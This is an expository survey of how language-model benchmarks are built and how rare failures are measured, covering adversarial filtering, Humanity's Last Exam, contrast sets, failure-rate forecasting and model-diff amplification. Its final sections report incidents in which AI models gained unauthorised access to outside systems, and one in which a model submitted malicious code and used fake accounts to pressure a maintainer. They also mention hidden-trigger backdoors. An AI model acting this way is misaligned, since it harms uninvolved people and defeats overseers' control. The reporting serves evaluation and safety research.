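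Repeating the filtering matters because removing one pattern leaves others in place. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable items in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining items. When they used the full procedure and kept the same number of items, it scored 62.6%.

The table shows accuracy on SNLI after filtering with three different models. The first, ESIM with GloVe word vectors, is the oldest and weakest.

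| Filtering model | RoBERTa | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| ESIM with GloVe | 78.9% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 71.4% | 61.8% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 57.0% | 77.8% |

AFLite filtered the training items as well as the test items, so the models in the last row also trained on less data. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on the original test after training on a random subset of the same size.

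Le Bras and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmark scores overstate what models can do. They note that people do much better than models on the filtered items, whereas RoBERTa did better than people on the original ones. The filter itself partly causes this reversal, because it removes items that are easy for a model, not items that are easy for people.

Tests on other data give better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. On the HANS items where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer, RoBERTa scored 94.1% after training on 182,000 filtered SNLI items, compared with 88.4% after training on all 550,000 and 56.6% after training on a random 182,000. The benefit was much smaller for images. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A after training on a filtered 40% of ImageNet and 8.5% after training on a random 40%, but 20.6% after training on the whole set. These results show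 that filtered items can be good training material, but not that they make a fair test.

### Changing the filtering model

In the SNLI table, RoBERTa leads BERT by 9.6 points when BERT does the filtering but by only 5.6 when RoBERTa does, which suggests that filtering may be unfair to the model that does it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) investigated this systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models, ranging from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to filter four datasets. These were SNLI, MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Unlike Le Bras and colleagues, they filtered only the test items for their comparisons and trained the models they evaluated on the unfiltered training data. They then ran all 18 models on every filtered test and averaged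 the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Stronger filtering models produced harder tests. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the large version of DeBERTa, the strongest model. On three of the datasets, a few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filtering model got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak filtering models may keep the items that contradict simple shortcuts, on which other weak models do especially badly.

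The rankings also depended on which model was used as the filter. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with a strong model greatly distorted the original order. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied with the filter.

Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or a strong filter may leave so many hard items that every model is close to guessing and the rankings become random. On MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, where guessing gives 33%. Eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a sampling error of about 1.5 points, enough to change the order of many closely ranked models even if the filter favoured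 no model.

Almost every model ranked several places lower than on the full test when the test had been filtered using a separately trained copy of the same pretrained model. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and no model rose. Randomness can't explain this, because if the order had simply become random, models in the lower half would have risen about as often as those in the upper half fell.

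Adversarial NLI shows a similar effect. In the second and third rounds, most models performed at chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the target of those rounds, scored markedly below chance. Phang and colleagues draw only tentative conclusions because few datasets of this kind exist and just two of their 18 models were targets.

Five people labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and the answer key is the label that at least three of them chose. The table shows how much they agreed, on average, on the items that remained after filtering.

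| Filtering model | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Weakest of the 18 | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Large | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Strongest of the 18 | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Agreement was about 90% on the items removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. The human scores that Le Bras and colleagues report for SNLI come from the same five sets of labels, so the fall from 88.1% to 77.8% in their table is largely the same effect. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the items are harder for people in any useful sense.

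Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the disputed items were difficult, how many were ambiguous and how many had the wrong label. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and testing whether models can predict how people's judgments divide. If a test accepts only one label per item, a model can lose points for giving an answer that a reasonable minority of people would choose.

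### Humanity's Last Exam

Developers still use this kind of filter, now often with several models at once. The best-known recent example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions on mathematics, the sciences and the humanities from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, tried to answer each question before a contributor could submit it. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right, which allowed for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to expert reviewers. The reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

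A question can pass an adversarial filter because the models answered it incorrectly or because the answer key is wrong. If the key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, so even an easy question passes.

In July 2025, the nonprofit research lab FutureHouse published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology answers. It covered the 321 text-only questions in those subjects, according to Ríos's *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). FutureHouse used its own literature-search AI and independent experts, and found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading and that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Ríos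 attributes the errors to the rule that admitted only questions the models had failed.

Phan and colleagues responded with reviews of their own. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in HLE as a whole and 18% of those in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed, so much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from how each side defined an error. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting.

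*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger revision by researchers at Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. They examined all 2,500 questions with outside experts, internal reviewers and repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so they do not affect scores.

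One correction involved speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft the second model should be expected to accept when the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the algorithm implies. Under the original key, a model that reasoned correctly from the algorithm was marked wrong.

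They tested eight models on the original and revised versions of the questions without images, and list detailed scores for seven. The table shows five of these. The last column is an estimate for questions whose wording and answer did not change. It is based on the gains on the full test, which for most models are about 26% as large as the gains on the corrected questions.

| Model | Full test: original, revised | Corrected questions: original, revised | Other questions |
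|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4%, 48.2% | 19.0%, 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0%, 46.8% | 20.0%, 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4%, 43.3% | 14.4%, 52.5% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9%, 36.4% | 7.9%, 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9%, 29.0% | 8.3%, 43.1% | 24% |

The models stayed in the same order on the full test, though GPT-5.2's deficit to Gemini shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is not in the table, gained 8.2 points on the full test, less than most of its competitors.

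The weaker models did much better on the corrected questions than on the others. Grok, for example, scored 43% on the corrected questions and about 24% on the rest. This is probably because many of the corrected questions were never very hard and had passed the screen because their answer keys were wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used models to find suspect questions and suggest repairs, so the new answers may be biased towards those that models give. The scores alone can't show how much each explanation contributes.

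Scores on the original version have risen a lot since HLE came out, when GPT-4o scored about 3%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, as it stood before the autumn 2026 releases, ranks Claude Fable 5 first, with 55.5% on 2,158 text-only questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. To score 100% on the original version, a model would have to reproduce the mistakes in the answer key.

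### What a low score means

The filtering model scores low mainly because of how the test was made. RoBERTa scores 62.6% on filtered SNLI, misjudging more than a third of the sentence pairs, but it misjudges only about 7% of unfiltered pairs from the same source. If a different model scores low, it fails on many of the same items as the filtering model, though some of those failures may be errors in the answer key.

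High scores are more informative than low ones. The rise on HLE from about 3% to over 55% is too large for lucky guesses to explain, so later models can answer many questions that the best models of 2024 got wrong. Some of the rise could still come from questions and answers that leaked into training data. Phan and colleagues caution against treating changes near the bottom of the scale as progress, because a model that failed a question during screening may guess the answer on another attempt.

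To make the comparison fairer, Phang and colleagues propose combining a varied group of filtering models, or weighting items according to which models' filters would keep them. They expect this to reduce the penalty for any single model and perhaps to stabilise the rankings, but they did not test either approach.

The result depends on the rule for combining the models. HLE's rule for exact-answer questions removes every item that any filtering model gets right. This treats those models alike by pushing all their scores towards zero, but it gives an advantage to any model outside the group. In the example, a third model that is no better than A or B would probably get some of the 50 remaining items right and take first place. Removing only the items that all the filtering models get right is fairer. A then keeps its 20-item lead over B, although that lead now appears as 13 points instead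 of two. The test is easier than under HLE's rule, and models outside the group still have a small advantage, because any mistakes they would have made on the removed items no longer count.

Neither rule removes items with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong, so the item tends to remain however many models take part, while each added model lets the filter remove more of the sound items. Phang and colleagues likewise expect that a group of filtering models would still over-select disputed items, since each of their 18 models did so individually. Developers therefore need to check the answers to the remaining items more thoroughly than those in an ordinary test. HLE's five-minute limit on reviewers made such checking unlikely.

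## Contrast sets: small edits that change the right answer

A *contrast set* is a group of near-identical items in which small edits usually change the right answer. People write these items without consulting any model, whereas an adversarial filter uses a model's failures to decide which items to keep, so its result depends on which model is used. When an edit changes the right answer, a model that follows the real distinction should change its answer too, but a model that relies on a shortcut, such as a telltale word that the edit leaves in place, will often repeat its old answer.

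Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed the method for language tests in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). One of their examples comes from NLVR2, in which a model sees two photographs and judges whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence correctly describes two chow dogs of similar colour, face to face. It becomes false if the editor writes "cats" instead of "dogs" or "three" instead of "two", or replaces one of the photographs.

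Adding more ordinary items would not have the same effect, because new items tend to share the accidental patterns of the old ones. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" rarely appears in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend that a test's developers edit some of its items themselves, without looking at model outputs. Most of their own edits took one to three minutes each, though edits to a grammar test took about 15.

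### Contrast consistency

*Contrast consistency* is the share of groups in which a model answers every item correctly, including the original. Two models can have the same accuracy but very different consistency. Suppose a test has 100 groups, each with one original item and three edited ones, and models C and D both get 340 of the 400 items right.

| Model | Item accuracy | Groups with errors | Errors in each of those groups | Contrast consistency |
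|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 85% | 60 | 1 | 40% |
| D | 85% | 15 | 4 | 85% |

D may lack some knowledge that 15 of the groups require, but it handles every edit in the other 85. C gets at least one item wrong in most groups, as a model might if it overlooked one kind of edit. These are the two extremes of consistency, which for an accuracy *a* and groups of *m* items is at most *a* and at least the larger of zero and 1 − *m*(1 − *a*). If errors were independent, consistency would be *a*ᵐ, which is 52% here. It would be 72% with pairs instead of groups of four, so consistency scores are comparable only between groups of the same size.

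Consistency also distinguishes a model that ignores the edit from one that guesses. On pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, a model that always gives both items the same answer gets exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. A model that guesses at random on each item also averages 50% accuracy, but its consistency averages 25%.

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, report both kinds of score for mathematics. They replaced numbers in competition problems with variables and generated up to five versions of each problem. For problems from AMC23, a 2023 competition, SRPO-Qwen-32B solved slightly more versions than Skywork-OR1-Math-7B (73.9% against 72.0%), but it solved every version of a problem less often (51.5% against 57.0%). The standard deviations of the two stricter scores are 4.5 and 3.6 points, so the reversal could be noise. Some versions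 keep the same answer, so not all of these are contrast sets in the usual sense.

The measured loss depends heavily on the scoring rule. Yao and colleagues report that six models with 7 billion parameters lost an average of 47.9% of their AMC23 score on the new versions when they had to solve every version of a problem to get credit for it. If each version counts separately, the average loss is about 15%.

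### The original ten datasets

Gardner and his co-authors built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one strong model of the time on each. The scoring method varies between rows, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge sentences about photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
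| MATRES | Put events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Parse grammar | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Tell whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Count and calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
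| MC-TACO | Judge how often or how long things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Models scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the contrast sets than on the original test sets. For IMDb, editors rewrote each of 488 reviews to reverse its verdict, and BERT classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. It misclassified only about 6% of the original reviews, so it must have given both versions the same label in most of the other pairs.

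The grammar pairs test whether a parser can tell which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs, less than the 25% expected from guessing at random between the verb and the noun. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly chose whichever word it associated more strongly with "with" and ignored the rest of the phrase. The same parser scores 95.7% on a standard grammar test, where such cases are too rare to affect the score much.

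### Similar methods with other purposes

Around the same time, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced *counterfactually augmented data*, which uses similar edits. They asked crowd workers to revise film reviews and sentence pairs just enough to change the label, mainly so that models could train on the originals and revisions together. Contrast sets are for testing, and Gardner and his co-authors kept theirs out of the training data because a model could otherwise learn the editors' habits as a new shortcut.

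*Behavioural checklists*, such as the CheckList method of Ribeiro and others (2020), start from a list of abilities, like handling negation. The tester writes many short cases for each ability, often from templates. Some cases have a known right answer. Others check that the output stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as a different person's name, or that it moves in an expected direction. Unlike a contrast set, which stays close to the items in an existing test, a checklist can cover abilities that the test omits.

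Rewordings that keep the right answer test for a different failure. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model which has memorised a question may fail when the question is rephrased, and may give the old answer when the question's meaning changes. A model that reasons should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. Rewording can still affect strong models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on one olympiad problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rephrasing, though this is a selected example and not an average.

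### Tests of recent models

Language models now score far higher on ordinary tests than they did in 2020, but edits that change the right answer can still lower their scores sharply. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, changed a single phrase in school-level problems and found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could lose 60% of their performance. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that override unusual instructions and solve a familiar kind of problem instead.

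*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems from MATH in two ways. A simple edit changes the answer but not the method needed to find it. A hard edit is about as small, but the original method no longer works. For example, one original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three speak in a set order, and consecutive speakers must sit next to each other. The answer becomes 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12.

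The best of the 18 models, o1-mini, scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of its errors and attributed 40% of them to memorised methods that the model applied without checking whether they still fitted.

Whether models with similar scores on the original items score differently on the edited ones depends heavily on the test. The last two rows below come from *The Riddle Riddle* and the engineering study, both from 2026.

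| Test | Models | Original or solvable items | Edited or impossible items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb, hard edits | Llama-3.1-8B; Mathstral-7B | 36.6%; 36.6% | 10.0%; 14.7% |
| MATH-Perturb, hard edits | o1-preview; Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.8%; 88.2% | 72.4%; 67.0% |
| Riddles | Claude Opus 4.6; Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.7%; 96.0% | 34.6%; 86.0% |
| Steel beams | Claude Opus 5.5; Claude Opus 5 | 100%; 100% | 100%; 5% |

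On MATH-Perturb, neither gap after the edits reaches twice its standard error, assuming the two models' scores are independent. The edits made the test harder for all the models but gave little evidence of differences that the original scores did not show.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models answered each item ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 1.7 points apart on the originals and 51 points apart on the edited versions.

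Fascendini and colleagues don't report contrast consistency, but we can estimate it within a narrow range from the accuracies. If we draw one response to a riddle and one to its edited version, both are right about 32% to 35% of the time for Claude and 82% to 86% for Gemini. The test is small. No model used an extended reasoning mode, so models that reason at length may do better.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports the clearest split in current models between solving possible problems and rejecting impossible ones. Yang and Wang gave 12 models descriptions of steel beams, some carrying loads that would make them collapse. The right response to these impossible designs is to decline to solve them. Six models solved all 20 possible designs, but they rejected 20, 20, 20, 15, 2 and 1 of the 20 impossible ones.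 The possible and impossible beams are separate random designs, not edited pairs, so the study cannot measure contrast consistency.

The two models with the lowest scores could calculate the collapse load accurately. On a new set of beams, they also rejected every impossible design when asked only whether the load was feasible. They could therefore identify impossible designs but didn't do so when asked for a full solution. A drop on edited items can result from the form of the request as well as from a missing ability.

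Pairing can also help explain a perfect safety score. *Lumen-bench* (2026) pairs harmful requests to AI agents with legitimate ones, such as paying a bribe and paying an authorised invoice. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful actions in these pairs. But Gemini completed all 110 legitimate tasks and Haiku completed only 61, so Haiku's perfect score may come partly from failing at that kind of task. The paired requests differ too much to count as minimal edits.

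### Objections

One objection is that edited items may simply be harder. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions in each of four datasets, with nobody answering items they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2. The riddles are stronger evidence against the objection, because 100 people did much better on the edited versions (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%), while the models' average fell from 84.9% to 50.7%. The objection is largely correct for MATH-Perturb, whose hard edits require more advanced mathematics by design. Its simple edits are a fairer test of whether a model can cope with a changed problem, and o1-mini passed that test.

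The drop may also come from memorised originals. If a model saw the questions and answers in training, its score on them will be too high and will fall on new questions. MATH-Perturb contains an unusually clear case. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the originals taken from MATH's training portion and 5.2% of those from its test portion. After simple edits that left the problems nearly identical, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively.

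Memory can also cause errors on the edited items. Fascendini and her co-authors gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and measured how closely they reproduced the rest. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the edited version. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, so the amount memorised cannot explain why only Claude's score fell sharply.

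Newly written items help separate memory from shortcuts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) examines why models can still label many MNLI sentence pairs with all the nouns deleted. The study used 368 new pairs that none of the tested models could have seen. For most of them, two other language models wrote a second sentence to pair with a recent one from Wikipedia, either in MNLI's style or without its best-known cues to the right label, and volunteers checked the labels. Without the nouns, all eight tested models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without those cues, which points to shortcuts rather than memory. Deleting nouns removes information without setting a new right answer, so the result supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't test contrast sets directly.

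A more lasting problem is that the overall score depends on which kinds of edits the editors choose to make. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 on questions to which editors had added a reasoning step, but 47.3 on those where they had changed the order of events. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend labelling each edit by type in advance and reporting a separate score for each type. They also warn that a high score can't prove that a model has learned a distinction, because editors can write only a few of the possible variations.

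Editors can make mistakes too, and using language models to catch those mistakes creates a bias. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines this bias in pairs of sentences where only one should be grammatical. If the checking models reject pairs that they misjudge, the test loses some of the items that similar models would fail. Human speakers can provide an independent check.

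### Shortcuts that all models share

Comparing models on ordinary items cannot reveal a mistake they all make, because they give the same wrong answer. A contrast set can reveal such a mistake even with a single model. If two items have different right answers and the model gives the same answer to both, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Controversial images offer a similar guarantee only when two models disagree about the same image, since at least one of them must then be wrong.

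In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models that read images answered yes-or-no questions about pictures of familiar subjects, such as whether an animal had four legs. All five scored 100% on the original pictures, so comparing their answers would have shown no difference between them. On altered pictures, such as a puma with five legs, their average accuracy was 25%. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the models were answering based on what the subjects usually look like.

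Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, found a shared weakness in a harder task, where models read a description of a dataset and predict which of several ways of training a neural network will work best on it. The researchers paired questions that differ only in the dataset. The models' accuracy was between 81% and 95% when the same option was best for both datasets, but between 46% and 50% when the best option changed. A model that ignored the dataset and chose the same option both times could score at most 50% on pairs of the second kind. Across all the pairs, the models changed their choice only 6% to 23% of the time.

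## Rare failures and the differences that matter for safety

Contrast sets can show that two models with similar scores differ on one kind of item, but not how much the difference matters once people use the models. An average score hides a safety-relevant difference when four conditions hold:

1. The difference recurs when someone reruns the test.
2. It falls in a class of cases that a tester can describe.
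3. That class occurs in use, or an attacker can seek it out.
4. A failure there costs far more than a failure on an average item.

The difference between GPTQ and AWQ on Qwen2.5-7B does not count as recurrent, because the better method changed with the calibration sample. Chang and colleagues trained small models whose differences between pretraining runs remained after correction for sampling noise, so those differences do count as recurrent.

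The 100 copies of BERT differed on sentences with the subject and object swapped. This class is easy to describe, so a tester can write more examples of it and check any new copy before release. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found differences between image classifiers that were harder to describe. Classifiers with radically different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but diverged considerably on a narrow subset of the images. Compression affected those images, and some classes of object, systematically more than others. The paper presents its method as a way to audit the unequal harm that compression can do. Disagreement identifies the images, but someone still has to work out what they have in common. Accuracy tests also usually contain no requests that a model should refuse, so an unchanged score after compression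 is no evidence that refusals are unchanged.

Swapped sentences are ordinary English, so they will appear in almost any application that reads text. Prompts designed to defeat safety training may be very rare in ordinary traffic, but their rarity gives little protection, because an attacker who finds one that works can send it repeatedly. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

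Models A and B make 90 and 110 errors on 1,000 items. Suppose A makes one dangerous error per 1,000 items and B makes one per 10,000. Per 1,000 items, A then makes 0.9 more dangerous errors than B and 20.9 fewer ordinary ones. B is the better choice if a dangerous error is more than about 23 times as harmful as an ordinary one, even though A's accuracy is two percentage points higher.

### What a thousand random items can miss

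A model that fails in a share *p* of cases gets through *n* random items without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For two models whose failure rates differ by a factor of ten, this gives:

| | Fails in 0.1% of cases | Fails in 0.01% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failures in 1,000 random items | 37% | 90% |
| Expected failures in a million uses | 1,000 | 100 |

If both models take independent tests of 1,000 items, the chance that neither fails is one in three, and the chance that the safer model fails more often than the other is about 4%.

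When a test finds no failures in *n* trials, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The limit is the failure rate *p* at which the test would have only a 5% chance of finding no failures. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the limit is about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.01% would have only a 5% chance of producing that result.

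The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. If a prompt tends to give the same result every time, ten runs of each of 100 prompts provide less information than 1,000 independent trials. A limit calculated from easy prompts applies only to easy prompts.

Testers need far fewer items if they know which kind of request the models fail on. Suppose that the failures in the table all come from one kind of request, which makes up 0.2% of use, and that the models fail on 50% and 5% of such requests. A random sample of 10,000 items for each model would contain about 20 of these requests, so the models would fail about 10 times and once, which is enough to tell them apart. A tester who wrote 20 such requests directly would expect the same number of failures from each model with one five-hundredth as many items. To estimate an overall failure rate, the tester would then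 need to weight the results by how common such requests are in use.

The rate of real incidents also depends heavily on which cases are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found these four and no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. The first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, among which the rate is one in 2.3 million. Anthropic had already found three of the incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. For someone planning another such test, the last rate is the most useful and the first would be badly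 misleading.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A thousand passes on a pass/fail test give little more than an upper limit on the failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same prompts by measuring each one's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest, so the method forecasts how high the largest elicitation probability will be as the number of prompts grows.

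Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Using a result from the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*,

log(−log *Q*(*n*)) = *c* − *k* log *n*,

where *c* and *k* are constants. They estimate the line from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Under the formula, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor whenever *n* grows tenfold. For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by another third to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000, and again to 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about one failure in 60 attempts, although a tester who tried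 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each substance. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

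The two models in the table above differ by only a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues also forecast how common the prompts that regularly cause failures would be, and with 1,000 test prompts their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six. A developer can use forecasts this rough as a warning that failures are coming, but they could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller check on full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more often than not. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. They also depend on prompts in use coming from the same source as those in the test, which would not hold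 for attackers who adapt to the model.

For a single prompt, *importance sampling* can estimate a failure rate too low to observe directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful responses are common, and then weighting each response by how likely the original model is to produce it, relative to the unsafe one. An overall rate across prompts still depends on which prompts are chosen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models produce responses that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates vary substantially with the source of the prompts as well as with the model.

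### Amplifying the difference between two versions

Forecasting requires a tester to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. As Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, tests written by people cover only risks that someone has already thought of. *Model diffing*, which compares two models directly, can find behaviour that nobody thought to test for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a simple approach based on a language model did about as well as one based on the models' internal workings.

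Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate what a round of training changed. A language model calculates its probabilities for the next token from scores called *logits*. The method takes the logits from before and after the training and samples from

amplified logits = after + α(after − before),

where α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's new probability by (new probability/old probability)^α and then rescales so that the total is 1. If training raised a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, amplification with α = 1 raises it to about 1%. Over a sentence, these increases multiply.

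| Model and behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad: harmful replies to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a training run: compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a hidden trigger phrase: the triggered output on prompts without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

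The OLMo result was an early warning. Near the start of training, 50,000 ordinary samples showed no compliance, but by the end the ordinary model complied once in 100 attempts.

Goodfire stresses that the method detects behaviour but does not measure how common it is. An amplified model may do something the real one would practically never do, so a finding needs a follow-up with one of the methods for estimating rates. The formula also amplifies only what training changed. If a model gave dangerous answers equally often before and after training, the two sets of logits cancel.

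Grading is also difficult at such low rates. A language model judged which of Llama's replies were harmful, and a random sample of those it flagged includes advice to try building a friendship with one's husband before leaving him. If a judge wrongly flags even one harmless reply in 10,000, those mistakes alone can produce a rate like the one in the first row. Mistakes that rare can't explain the amplified rate of 1 in 30, unless amplification also makes the replies stranger and harder to judge.

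### Replays of a testing incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied a case in which models behaved very differently in a rare kind of situation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The test allowed internet access and ran without the usual safeguards. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

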